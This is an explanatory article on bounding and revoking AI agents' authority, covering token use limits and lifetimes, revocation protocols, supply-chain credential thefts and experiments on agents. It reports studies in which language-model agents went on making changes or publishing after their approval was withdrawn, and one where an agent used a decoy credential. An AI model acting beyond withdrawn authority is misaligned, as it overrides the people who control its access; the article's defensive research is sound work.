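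The important result is a theorem about the use limit, proved without a simulation. Suppose a credential allows *n* calls and the agent has already made *k* when the issuer withdraws permission. The agent can make *n* − *k* more calls before it must ask for a new credential, which the issuer refuses. A faster agent reaches that point sooner but cannot make more calls.

At a steady speed, a use limit has no advantage over a suitable lifetime. The purchasing agent would use up a 50-use token in 25 seconds, so a 25-second token would allow the same number of calls and need renewing just as often. The two limits differ when the speed changes. A thief making 100 calls a second could make 2,500 with the 25-second token but only 50 with the use-limited one. Parakhin's threshold of ten calls a second is therefore also hard to defend as a general rule, because a five-second token allows 50 calls at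 that speed too.

A use limit needs an expiry time as well. Without one, an agent that stopped after ten calls would leave behind a credential with 40 remaining uses, which somebody could find and use a year later. With both limits, the number of further calls is at most the smaller of *r* × (*R* + *s*) and *n* − *k*. An agent that makes fewer than one call every six seconds would reach the five-minute expiry before its fiftieth use.

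Parakhin says his theorem limits the number of operations, not the harm they do. An attacker who knows that only 50 calls remain can choose the 50 most harmful. He also notes that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after it loses access.

### Who keeps the count

The supplier can check an expiry date without a record of earlier calls. A use limit requires someone to count how often the agent has used the credential, and what the limit protects against depends on who keeps the count.

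In Parakhin's simulation, the agent keeps its own count and asks for a new credential when the count reaches zero. The documentation from hipvlady assigns the counting to the agent's runtime, the software that makes calls for the model. A runtime can restrain a model that has read a malicious email, as long as the model cannot change the runtime. But a thief who copies the credential can use it from another machine, where no program is counting. The theorem therefore holds against theft only if a party that can refuse calls keeps the count.

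The supplier could store the number of uses left on each credential, provided each credential had a unique number. But if the ordering service ran on ten servers that counted separately, a thief could use a 50-use credential 50 times on each server, or 500 times in total.

The servers therefore need a shared record. Zhou and Zhang explain that a server must check what remains and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two servers can each see one remaining use, accept a call, and reduce the count to zero. For the purchasing agent, the shared record must be updated 172,800 times a day. If the record is unavailable, the supplier must either refuse calls or accept them uncounted.

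The issuer could keep the count instead, but the supplier would then have to check with the issuer on every call, and each check would also reveal any revocation. A use limit would then add nothing after the furniture maker withdrew the grant, but it would still limit misuse that nobody had noticed.

Lost replies make counting harder. If the connection fails after an agent places an order, the agent may try again. Zhou and Zhang recommend giving each operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the supplier can recognise a repeat and avoid filling the order twice. They add that an AI agent, unlike other software, may respond to a failure by making a new plan, splitting the order in two or switching to another tool, and the new attempt will then have a different identifier.

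*EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), an IETF draft standard, has the system count any operation that may have had an effect against the agent's budget, even if this is unconfirmed. The agent may run out of budget early, but lost replies cannot cause it to exceed its limit.

Delegation can multiply a use limit as well. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that may buy one item delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. The draft prevents this by moving authority from parent to child instead of copying it. If the purchasing agent has 50 uses and gives 20 to a second agent, it keeps 30. This works only while a single system can update both balances in one step, so two suppliers that share no records would each need a separate budget.

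The other drawback is more frequent renewal. Parakhin estimates this overhead by dividing the time a renewal takes, in ticks, by the number of uses the credential allows. A one-tick renewal means an overhead of 2% for a 50-use credential and 10% for a 10-use one. He regards limits below five uses as no better than pushed revocation.

These percentages leave out most of the waiting. At 100 operations per tick, Parakhin's fast agent uses up its 50-use credential in half a tick and then waits one tick for the next. It would spend two thirds of its time waiting and average about 33 operations per tick. It could avoid this by requesting the next credential early, but it would then hold up to 100 uses instead of 50.

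Renewing its credential every 25 seconds would barely slow the purchasing agent, because each renewal would take only a tenth of a second. Its issuer would have to sign 3,456 credentials a day, compared with 288 if each one lasted five minutes.

### What thieves did with long-lived credentials

In August 2025 someone stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft, whose Drift chatbot many companies had connected to Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the data thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August.

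Cloudflare (2025), one of hundreds of companies affected, reconstructed what the attacker did in its Salesforce account:

1. At 22:14 on 12 August, the attacker logged in with a stolen credential and listed the kinds of data in the account.
2. Over the next four days, the attacker returned several times to examine the customer-support records, count them and look up how many calls Salesforce would allow.
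3. At 11:11:56 on 17 August, the attacker started a bulk export, which copied the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds.
4. Less than half a minute later, the attacker deleted the export job to hide what had happened.

Cloudflare found out on 23 August, six days after the theft and three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens.

Neither report gives the credential's lifetime or specifies whether the thief at Cloudflare had an access token or a refresh token. With only a five-minute access token, the thief would have lost access on the first evening, after seeing little more than a list of data types. A refresh token could have let the thief continue until someone intervened.

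The export itself would have finished before a five-minute token expired. A thief who already knew how the records were organised, perhaps from an earlier victim, would not have needed the four days of preparation. A limit on the number of times the token could be used would not have been much of an obstacle either, since Cloudflare's timeline has only about 20 entries for activity inside Salesforce, and one of them covers the whole export. A limit on how much data one job could export would have helped more.

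Cloudflare responded by replacing the secrets for its outside services every week. About four and a half days passed between the first login and the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of happening in between. Even then, it would have stopped the thief only if whoever took the old secret couldn't also take the new one.

A theft at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, is a clearer case for short lifetimes. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), malicious code ran on its build machines at 19:21 on 11 May 2026 and leaked several credentials. The company thought it had replaced them all, but it missed one that belonged to a software bot.

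The attacker first used that credential at 07:21 on 14 May, 60 hours after the leak. Six hours later the attacker began copying Grafana's code, and a ransom demand followed the next day. At 19:33 on 16 May, five days after the leak, Grafana suspended the affected credentials it knew of. The review does not give the credential's lifetime, but a one-hour credential would have expired 59 hours before the attacker first tried to use it. Expiry would have disabled the credential that Grafana's staff overlooked, though the attacker could have obtained new ones if the bot had also leaked a secret for doing so. Grafana has since introduced a service that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

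### What thieves did with short-lived tokens

The malicious code at Grafana came from an attack on TanStack, a group of open-source packages for building websites. The attack used short-lived tokens. TanStack published its packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, with a method called trusted publishing. Each time the project's release job runs on GitHub, it can request a token that identifies the job, and npm accepts the token as permission to publish, so the project stores no npm password.

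TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence for 11 May 2026:

1. In the morning, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic check ran the attacker's program and saved altered files in a cache that the release job also used.
2. At 19:15, a maintainer approved an unrelated change. This started the release job, which loaded the altered files.
3. The malicious code read a publishing token from the memory of the build machine and sent packages directly to npm.
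4. The first batch reached npm at 19:20:39, 4 minutes and 55 seconds after the job had started. The job ended eight seconds later.
5. A second release job, which had started at 19:16:22, published another batch at 19:26:14.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions across 42 packages. An outside researcher reported them at about 19:50, and TanStack began marking them as unsafe at about 21:00. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, confirms that npm accepted the packages through the legitimate publishing arrangement.

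TanStack does not state the token's lifetime, but a shorter lifetime would have made little difference. GitHub creates the token when the job requests it, and according to the postmortem, any code running in the job can make that request. Malicious code that was ready to publish could probably have done so with even a 30-second token. A 50-use limit would not have prevented the attack either, since each batch contained about 42 packages.

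The short lifetime may have limited what happened afterwards, because the attacker did not get an npm password that would still work the next day. But computers that installed the packages ran code that searched for other credentials, including long-lived ones. Grafana's machines ran the code within about 80 seconds of the first batch.

The three cases compare as follows. None of the reports gives the lifetime of the credential:

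| Incident | Time to first use | Time from first use to main harm | Time from first use to loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, through Salesloft Drift | Not stated | 4 days 13 hours | 7–8 days |
| Grafana Labs | 60 hours after the leak | 6 hours | 60 hours |
| TanStack, first batch | Under 5 minutes after the job started | None | Probably seconds, when the job ended |

The three incidents show that a one-hour lifetime can stop an attacker who waits for days, but an attacker whose code is already running next to the credential may need only seconds. Three incidents are too few to show how fast thieves usually act, and companies that publish detailed reports may not be typical.

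Short lifetimes do even less to limit an attacker who controls the account used to get the tokens. On 1 June 2026, someone used a Red Hat maintainer's account to publish more than 30 malicious npm packages. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how the attacker added a fake release job to temporary branches of the code, and the job obtained valid publishing tokens. If a token had expired too soon, the attacker could have run the job again to get another.

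The attack on axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests, did not need a short-lived token. According to VentureBeat (2026), the project had set up trusted publishing but still had an older npm token, and npm used the older token when both were available. npm did not remove old tokens when a project switched to trusted publishing, so the maintainers would have had to delete theirs.

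## Work that continues after a credential expires

Suppose the purchasing agent's token expires at 10:05 and the issuer refuses to renew it. The supplier then rejects any new calls, but some calls the agent made before then may have started work that no longer depends on the token.

### Three things an expired token can leave behind

The agent may have obtained other credentials. For example, at 10:03 it uses its token to create a key for the supplier's delivery service, so that the warehouse can reschedule shipments. If the supplier gives the key no expiry date, anyone who holds it can still redirect the furniture maker's deliveries next year. A rule that delegated authority can't outlast the authority it came from helps only if the supplier applies it to such keys.

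A temporary approval can leave a standing permission in the same way. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes how this happens in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user permanently approves a type of command, Codex saves the start of the command in a rules file, but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval. Later sessions load the same file, so Codex no longer asks before running any command that begins the same way, even in another project. In a test confined to temporary files, a saved rule allowed a change that Codex's sandbox would otherwise have blocked.

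The agent may also have given a service a job to do later. For example, at 10:04 it sets up a standing order for 20 boxes of screws every Monday at 02:00. The supplier checks the token when it accepts the order, but its scheduler doesn't check again each Monday, so the boxes keep arriving after the token expires.

Finally, the agent may have completed an action before its token expired. If it has paid a €2,000 deposit on timber, the token's expiry doesn't return the money, and somebody has to authorise a refund as a new transaction. If it has copied the supplier's trade prices into a spreadsheet, the copy remains after the token expires.

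*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a September 2026 paper by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, says a job becomes a completed act when a service makes its last decision about authority. If the bank accepts the deposit payment at 10:04 and will not check again, the payment is complete then, even if the money arrives the next day.

### Following everything back to the grant

Revoking a token, or letting it expire, blocks only one way an agent can act. Zhu and Wang illustrate the problem with a worker program supported by two grants. Suppose the furniture maker has a delivery agent that serves both the purchasing agent and the sales department. The purchasing agent reserves a lorry and leaves a message in the delivery agent's queue to confirm the reservation. The furniture maker then cancels the purchasing task, revokes the token and sees that the purchasing agent's program has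 stopped. All three steps have worked, but the delivery agent can still read the message and confirm the reservation.

Shutting down the delivery agent would prevent this, but it would also halt the sales department's deliveries. Zhu and Wang therefore trace authority back to the original grant, which they call the root, instead of tracing which program started which. Their procedure has five steps:

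1. The issuer permanently records that the grant has ended. From then on it refuses to issue or extend anything under it.
2. The system lists every credential, job and message that relies on the grant.
3. Each service puts up a fence, which means that it refuses any further action under the old grant at the point where the action would become final.
4. Each service produces a signed receipt for every action it accepted before its fence went up, and accounts for every job it passed to another service.
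5. A separate program combines the services' reports into a verdict.

The fourth step covers messages in transit because separate reports can miss them. The supplier may truthfully report that it has no unfinished jobs just after sending one to the courier, and the courier may truthfully report the same just before that job arrives. The procedure finds such jobs by matching each message sent with exactly one record of what happened to it.

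Shared work can continue if another grant is enough to support it. For example, if the sales department's grant also permits the lorry booking, the delivery agent can switch the booking to that grant, but only after a new authorization decision for exactly the same job. If the booking needed both grants, it has to end.

The verdict has three possible values:

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | Example |
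|---|---|---|
| Closed ("quiescent") | Everything under the grant has ended, has moved to another sufficient grant, or has a receipt showing that the service accepted it before the fence went up | The supplier has cancelled the Monday order and nothing else remains |
| Open ("not quiescent") | At least one item can still act | The message about the lorry is still in the queue |
| Unknown ("indeterminate") | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The courier cannot list its scheduled jobs |

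The verdict is "open" if any item is known to be open, even if other evidence is missing. An "unknown" verdict never becomes "closed" just because time has passed, since a courier with no jobs left can look the same from outside as a courier with one delayed job.

Expiry counts as evidence about a single credential, and only if the service uses a trusted clock, with stated limits on clock errors and on how long other systems may keep accepting the credential. Any credentials obtained with it must also be accounted for. An expired purchasing token can therefore meet the conditions for "closed" while the Monday order the agent placed with it is still open.

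### The late-action tests

To test the procedure, Zhu and Wang had a worker program schedule an action, acknowledge an instruction to cancel it, and then attempt it anyway. They varied what the controller did in between:

| What the controller did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Also ended the grant, with no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Ended the grant and put up a fence | 0 of 2 |
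| The same, followed by a restart or an attempt from a program with outdated records | 0 of 2 |

Ending the grant was not enough to stop the worker's action, because the worker had scheduled it beforehand. Stopping it also required the fence. These seven cases belonged to a set of 17, which also covered missing evidence, shared grants and messages in transit. All 17 had the expected outcome. Eleven ended in a verdict on the grant: six closed, three open and two unknown. A separately written checking program agreed on all 17 and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified and rehashed to look intact.

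The tests ran locally, with harmless records instead of real orders and no outside services. They are good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but they don't show whether suppliers and couriers could follow those rules. If even one courier can neither list its jobs nor put up a fence, the verdict stays "unknown".

### Checking authority when an action becomes final

A fence requires the service to check authority just before it commits an action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorization. Suppose the buyer approves an order for oak at 10:00 and withdraws the approval at 10:01, while the agent is still preparing the order. At 10:02 the supplier checks only that the oak is still in stock at the same price, so it accepts the order despite the withdrawal.

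Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, the supplier must find an approval that is still in force and covers exactly this order. The facts behind the approval must still be true, any steps it depends on must be complete, and the task must not have been cancelled.

A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Say the buyer approves oak at €40 a board. The price rises to €55, and she approves that too, but then withdraws the second approval. A careless service might check separately whether any approval is in force (the €40 one is) and whether any approval matches the current price (the €55 one does). It would then sell oak at €55, which she no longer approves.

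The check and the action must also happen in one indivisible step, such as a single database transaction, or the approval can disappear between them. Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a separate service that held support tickets. An agent prepared a change to a ticket, and its approval then lapsed either before the last check or just after it. Every combination had the same result in all 15 runs:

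| Check before the change | Approval lapsed before the check | Approval lapsed just after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Whether the ticket is unchanged | Change made | Change made |
| Approval and ticket, in a separate step | Refused | Change made |
| A single-use reservation, used up by the change itself | Refused | Refused |

The reservation is needed because no single transaction could cover both services. The approval service issues it for one exact change, with an expiry time, and the ticket service uses it up as it makes the change. Like other short-lived credentials, the reservation works until it expires, even if the approval lapses after it is issued. The table doesn't cover that case, because every approval in these runs lapsed before the reservation was issued.

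The lifetime can be very short, though. In a test with 16 programs changing different records across two cloud machines, 96.75% of attempts succeeded with 100-millisecond reservations. The whole sequence typically took about 50 milliseconds in tests without competing requests. For the purchasing agent, a reservation like this would cut the exposure on an order from five minutes to about a tenth of a second, plus any clock error.

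### Will agents notice that their authority has gone?

If agents reliably stopped when they lost their authority, services would need these checks less. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority when the service did not stop it:

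| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some of the requests.)

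The "no signal" column overstates how careless the models were, because they had no way to see the change in 22 of the 36 runs. In the other 14, rereading the records would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead 8 times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went ahead 9 times. A status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in 12.

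In a second experiment, agents fixed a software bug and published the result. The release service withdrew its approval after the agent had read it. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published without authority in all 12 runs where the service checked only the state of the code, and in none of the 12 where it also checked the approval. The unauthorised versions all passed their software tests, so the tests did not reveal the missing approval. When refused, the agents published to a separately approved test site in 11 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other.

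Protected services scored perfectly partly because the service and the scorer apply the same rule, so the results for existing software are more informative. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves an action, but it doesn't recheck the approval or the records when the agent resumes. In 23 runs where something changed during the pause, it carried out all 28 changes the agents had requested. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the system refused all 28.

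### Ending authority when its purpose ends

A token expires at a set time, whether or not the agent has finished using it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system called Portico that instead ends a coding agent's temporary permissions when the part of the task that needed them is over. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit a second file until the tests for that change pass. The signal that this part is over has to come from a trusted source, such as a test that Portico ran itself, so the agent can't extend a permission by claiming that it still has work to do.

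To isolate the effect of closing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. After permissions had closed, Portico refused all 10 attempts to reread a file, all six scripted writes, and all six actions attempted by a language model, which included network requests. The other version allowed every attempt. These results confirm that the mechanism works but don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

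Portico can still miss an action that it has permitted but that hasn't taken effect when the permission closes. To prevent this, the system must either process the closure before the action takes effect or check the permission again immediately beforehand, which is commit-time authorization.

### Tying overnight jobs to live authority

An obvious reply to all this is that services could refuse to run a job unless the credential behind it still works. Applied literally to the purchasing agent, this would break almost every overnight job. If the supplier saved the five-minute token with each order and checked it at 02:00, it would reject any job scheduled more than five minutes ahead. The supplier needs to tie the job to the grant:

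| Overnight job | Tied to the five-minute token | Tied to the grant |
|---|---|---|
| An order queued at 18:00 for 02:00 | Refused | Runs, unless the furniture maker has withdrawn the grant |
| A three-hour stock report | Stops at the first check after five minutes | Finishes |
| A standing order that outlasts the 90 days | Refused | Refused, as it should be |
| An order placed on day 90 for dispatch on day 91 | Refused | Refused, although the buyer probably still wants it |

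The supplier could store the grant's identifier with the job and ask the issuer at 02:00 whether the grant is still valid, but an issuer outage at that hour would delay every order. Alternatively, the supplier could keep the order as a draft until the agent confirms it with a fresh token. This works for the purchasing agent, which runs all night, but not for an agent that shuts down at six.

The check can be a small piece of software. Santos-Grueiro's connection to LangChain took 187 lines of code. It is harder to make sure that every route to a final order, including automatic retries and orders that staff restart by hand, passes through the check. If the supplier passes part of the job to a courier, the courier needs a check too.

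The supplier must also decide which changes invalidate an approval. If it ties each order to the whole price list, an overnight change to the price of varnish will block an order for screws. In the LangChain tests, changes to a field that the agents had never read caused three or four refusals per model. Batches can fail for a similar reason. All five models grouped two changes to one ticket under approvals for the same version. The first change created a new version, so the service refused the second. In another test, checking only the facts that mattered for each action avoided all nine needless refusals.

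There is little evidence on how much legitimate work such rules would stop. The nearest figures come from *Lingering Authority*. Coding agents completed all 42 tasks on real software projects when permissions lasted for the whole task, but only 31 when Portico closed permissions early. Some permissions closed too soon, some tasks had no trusted way to reopen them, and some agents never requested new ones. An overnight job could fail for any of these reasons, with nobody awake to approve it again.

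The day-90 order is the hardest to handle with a single rule. The supplier could issue a separate authorization for that order alone, valid until dispatch, but it would remain valid even if the furniture maker discovered that evening that someone had hijacked the agent. The supplier would need a way to cancel the authorization and to know why the grant had ended. It should normally fill orders it has already accepted if the grant ended as planned, but hold them until the buyer has reviewed them if the agent was hijacked.

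## Revoking access before it expires

A supplier that can cancel an authorization as soon as something goes wrong has less need for five-minute tokens. For this reason, Microsoft goes against the trend towards shorter lifetimes and extends some access tokens from one hour to as much as 28 hours. It relies on messages between its services to revoke them early.

To cancel a credential, the furniture maker or its software tells the issuer, and the issuer's decision must then reach the supplier.

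### Telling the issuer

The OAuth revocation standard covers only the first stage. The agent's software sends the issuer the token to revoke and proves its identity, so both must be online. Lodderstedt and colleagues require issuers to support this for refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. If an issuer cannot revoke access tokens, the current one keeps working until it expires, even after the issuer revokes the refresh token.

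The standard is mainly for cleanup, such as when a customer logs out or uninstalls an application. It is little help against a hijacked agent, because the revocation request has to come from the client that holds the token. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, a working draft, proposes letting a company's security software or an outside login service make the request too. The issuer would then revoke all of a user's tokens. If the buyer had approved several agents, this would stop the others along with the hijacked one.

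### Asking the issuer on every call

With introspection, the supplier sends the token to the issuer and asks whether it is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies that the reply is either "true", usually with details such as the scope and expiry date, or "false". The issuer should not explain a "false", so that it reveals no more than necessary. The supplier therefore cannot tell from the reply whether a grant ended as planned or because someone hijacked the agent. It would need to know this before deciding what to do with orders it has already accepted.

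With introspection, a revoked token stops working almost immediately, but the issuer has to be online whenever the agent calls. For the purchasing agent, the supplier asks the issuer about the token 172,800 times a day. Storing each answer for 30 seconds cuts that to 2,880, but a revoked token may then work for another 30 seconds, enough for 60 calls. Richer forbids the supplier to keep an answer past the token's expiry and suggests that highly sensitive services store none at all.

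*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* favours a check of this kind, on the grounds that network access is now so common that the extra delay is usually acceptable. Besides five-minute tokens, it lists two alternatives:

- **Checking the whole chain.** Each token refers to the one above it, and the supplier checks them all. Cancelling the purchasing agent's grant then also stops the price agent to which it delegated. The delay grows with the length of the chain, so if each check takes 50 milliseconds, a chain of three takes 150.
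- **A cryptographic accumulator.** The issuer publishes one short value that stands for all the valid tokens, and each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set. When the issuer removes a token and publishes a new value, that token's proof no longer passes.

With the accumulator, the supplier doesn't have to ask about each token separately, but the cryptography is complex. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026) add in *Token Status List (TSL)* that such methods still have trouble with large numbers of tokens and have no standard yet.

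### Downloading a list

Looker and colleagues propose a simpler method, in which the issuer gives each token a position in a long list of bits, where 0 might mean valid and 1 revoked. The issuer compresses, signs and publishes the list. The supplier downloads it and looks up the bit for each token it receives. A list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. If the issuer uses two bits per token, it can also mark some tokens as suspended.

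The supplier can check a stored copy of the revocation list, so the issuer doesn't have to be online when the agent calls and doesn't learn which token the supplier is checking. But the copy may be out of date. If the issuer publishes every ten minutes and the supplier keeps each copy for ten, a revocation can take almost 20 minutes to have any effect. A five-minute token would have expired by then, so lists make more sense for tokens that last hours or days. Looker and colleagues see lists as a way to avoid short lifetimes, since constantly reissuing tokens burdens the issuer.

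### Sending an event

In the fourth method, the issuer tells the supplier as soon as something happens. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such messages, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what some of them mean. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes both, approved the final versions in September 2025. According to Tulshibagwale (2025), who co-wrote CAEP, companies had worked on them for more than six years.

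The issuer and the supplier first agree on which events to share and how to deliver them. When the furniture maker withdraws the agent's grant, the issuer signs a "session revoked" message. It can push the message to the supplier straight away or hold it until the supplier asks for new messages. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, an early draft (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2024), mentions "robotic" as well as human users, so agents are within its scope.

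A message can also include a reason, such as "Access attempt from multiple regions", an example in the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025). The supplier could learn from such a reason that the agent was hijacked, but the field is optional. Products also differ in which events they support. The foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for three kinds of event (revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance) but doesn't require every product to handle all three.

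The methods compare as follows, with ordinary expiry for reference:

| Method | Who must be online | Delay after the issuer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation request alone | The client and the issuer, at the request | The token's remaining lifetime, if the supplier checks tokens by itself |
| Introspection | The supplier and the issuer, at each check | None, or as long as the supplier stores answers |
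| Status list | The supplier and the list's host, at each download | The time between lists plus the time the supplier stores one |
| Pushed event | The issuer and the supplier, at delivery | Delivery, plus the time to reach all the supplier's servers |
| Expiry | The agent and the issuer, at each renewal | The token's remaining lifetime plus any clock leeway |

### Microsoft's 28-hour tokens

Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, is the best-known user of such events. Its version, continuous access evaluation, became generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026).

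Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes first. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, its main documentation page, reports that they made its products less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk. It therefore built a channel between Entra and the services that accept its tokens:

1. An application such as Outlook obtains an access token that may last up to 28 hours.
2. An administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens, and Entra sends an event to the email service.
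3. Outlook presents its token. The email service finds the event and refuses the call, although the token has not expired.
4. The refusal includes a "claims challenge", which tells Outlook to stop using its stored token and ask Entra for a new one.
5. Entra checks the user's situation again and, in this case, asks the user to sign in.

An application that doesn't understand the challenge would keep presenting the same token, so Microsoft gives its tokens the normal one-hour lifetime. In September 2026, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) still quoted the 28-hour figure and questioned whether longer lifetimes were necessarily good.

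How quickly access ends depends on what has changed:

| Change | Delay in Microsoft's services |
|---|---|
| The user moves to a forbidden network address | None |
| An administrator disables the account or revokes its refresh tokens, or the user changes the password | Usually near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator changes an access policy or a group's membership | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy changes |

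Fifteen minutes is a clear improvement on a one-hour token, but it is three times the lifetime of the purchasing agent's token.

Microsoft claims that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security. The stability claim is easy to accept, since a 28-hour token will usually outlast an issuer outage of an hour or two. The security claim holds only where the events work, and Entra goes back to issuing one-hour tokens in some cases where they don't. For example, it does this when a customer's list of permitted network addresses has more than 5,000 ranges, because the services then can't follow changes of location in real time.

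The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps tokens at one hour and refuses developers eight-hour tokens because the ministry could not end a user's session before a stolen token expired. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a moderately encouraging outside test of Microsoft's system, in which a token of about 24 hours stopped working after the tester blocked the user, though only "eventual[ly]" and with some caveats.

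Coverage is much more limited for software that acts under its own identity, as many agents do. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, only Microsoft Graph, through which programs reach a company's mail, files and calendars, accepts revocation events about such software. The three events are an administrator disabling the software's account, an administrator deleting it, and Entra rating it as high risk. Developers must opt in, and the system doesn't cover "managed identities", whose credentials Microsoft looks after for the customer. An agent that reads the furniture maker's mail through Graph could therefore lose access within minutes, but these events would not reach a timber supplier.

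### A delivered message may not stop the agent

A supplier may accept a revocation message and still let the agent carry on, if the message never reaches the servers that handle its orders. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set out to measure this gap. They divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
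| C1 | The issuer has put a message in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent and has sent a receipt |
| C5 | None of the agent's later calls has had any effect during a set period |

(A gateway here is the software in front of a tool that decides whether to let a call through.)

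The first four stages don't show whether the last two have happened. Suppose two revocations have identical records up to C3. In one, every gateway refuses the agent. In the other, a cable between the receiver and one gateway has failed, and a call gets through. Someone who sees only those records can't tell the two cases apart, and calling the revocation "complete" would be wrong in the second.

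Liu and colleagues set up this situation on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. The issuer was Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server. It sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it to four gateways. The researchers then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call would create a file or a database row if a gateway allowed it. In the fault condition, a firewall rule stopped the second receiver from contacting its gateways but left everything else working.

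The second receiver still acknowledged and stored every message, but its four gateways allowed all 112 calls they received, and all of them took effect. No call got through with normal delivery or after the researchers removed the fault. The results were the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a second set of machines.

The 112 calls make up 49.78% of the total because the researchers assigned that share to the second receiver, so the percentage doesn't apply outside the experiment. They say they measured what happens when this link fails and have no estimate of how often it fails in practice.

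They also tried the fault on a live agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which worked on ten file and database tasks. They revoked its access just after its first tool call and let it decide what to do next. Each condition had 20 runs:

| | Later calls | Allowed | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gateway applied the revocation | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| The message stopped at the receiver | 344 | 344 | 145 |

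The first row has so few calls partly because the refused agents soon gave up. The agent completed very few of its tasks in any condition, so the test is better evidence about what it attempted than about useful work.

A second delivery route may not repair the fault. Keycloak can both push messages to receivers and let receivers collect them, but once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed message, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer makes it available to collect. Liu and colleagues conclude that a repair has to start from a missing gateway receipt or from a separate record that the gateways can read directly.

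A simulation of 1,000 gateways compared ten ways of ending access while an operator suppressed some of the messages. At 20% suppression, only two met all the requirements, which were pushed messages with a separate repair route and gateways that regularly read a signed list of revocations. Pushed messages with the repair route let through fewer than one unauthorised call per gateway, compared with about 51 for the list, but exceeded the researchers' limit on messages at 50% suppression. A 60-second expiry was bound to fail because one requirement was proof that each gateway had applied an explicit revocation, which expiry doesn't involve. Its failure is not evidence that access continued after 60 seconds.

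The furniture maker should ask its supplier for more than an acknowledgement. If ten servers handle orders, it needs a receipt from each, and ideally a check that no later order went through. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that collects this evidence and marks a revocation complete only when none is missing. The program covers only the servers on its list, so an eleventh server that was left off could still accept orders after the revocation.

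### Using a decoy credential to raise the alarm

All these methods start when somebody decides to revoke access. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tests a way to automate that decision. The defender leaves a fake credential where no legitimate user should need to look. Any attempt to use it raises an alarm, and for the next 15 minutes a gateway blocks whoever tried it, even if they also hold a genuine credential.

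In one trial in November 2026, five AI agents played attackers against a mock records service. Three of them used the decoy. The gateway cut those three off 39, 54 and 59 seconds after they received it and refused their 58 later requests. The other agents kept their access.

Those times mostly show how long the agents took to try the decoy, because the gateway blocked each one at its first attempt. A separate test better measures the speed of the response. An attacking program with a valid token logged in to a decoy server, and the gateway refused its next request at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. The gateway's response was far faster than Microsoft's 15 minutes, but a single gateway made all the decisions, so the message could not get lost on the way to other servers.

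The alarm also caught a legitimate agent in another trial. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the decoy, used that instead and lost its access. Decoys rely on honest users leaving them alone, and a language model that tries whatever looks useful may not. Ghifiardi recommends temporary, narrow blocks, so that an agent blocked by mistake loses 15 minutes of access rather than its whole grant.

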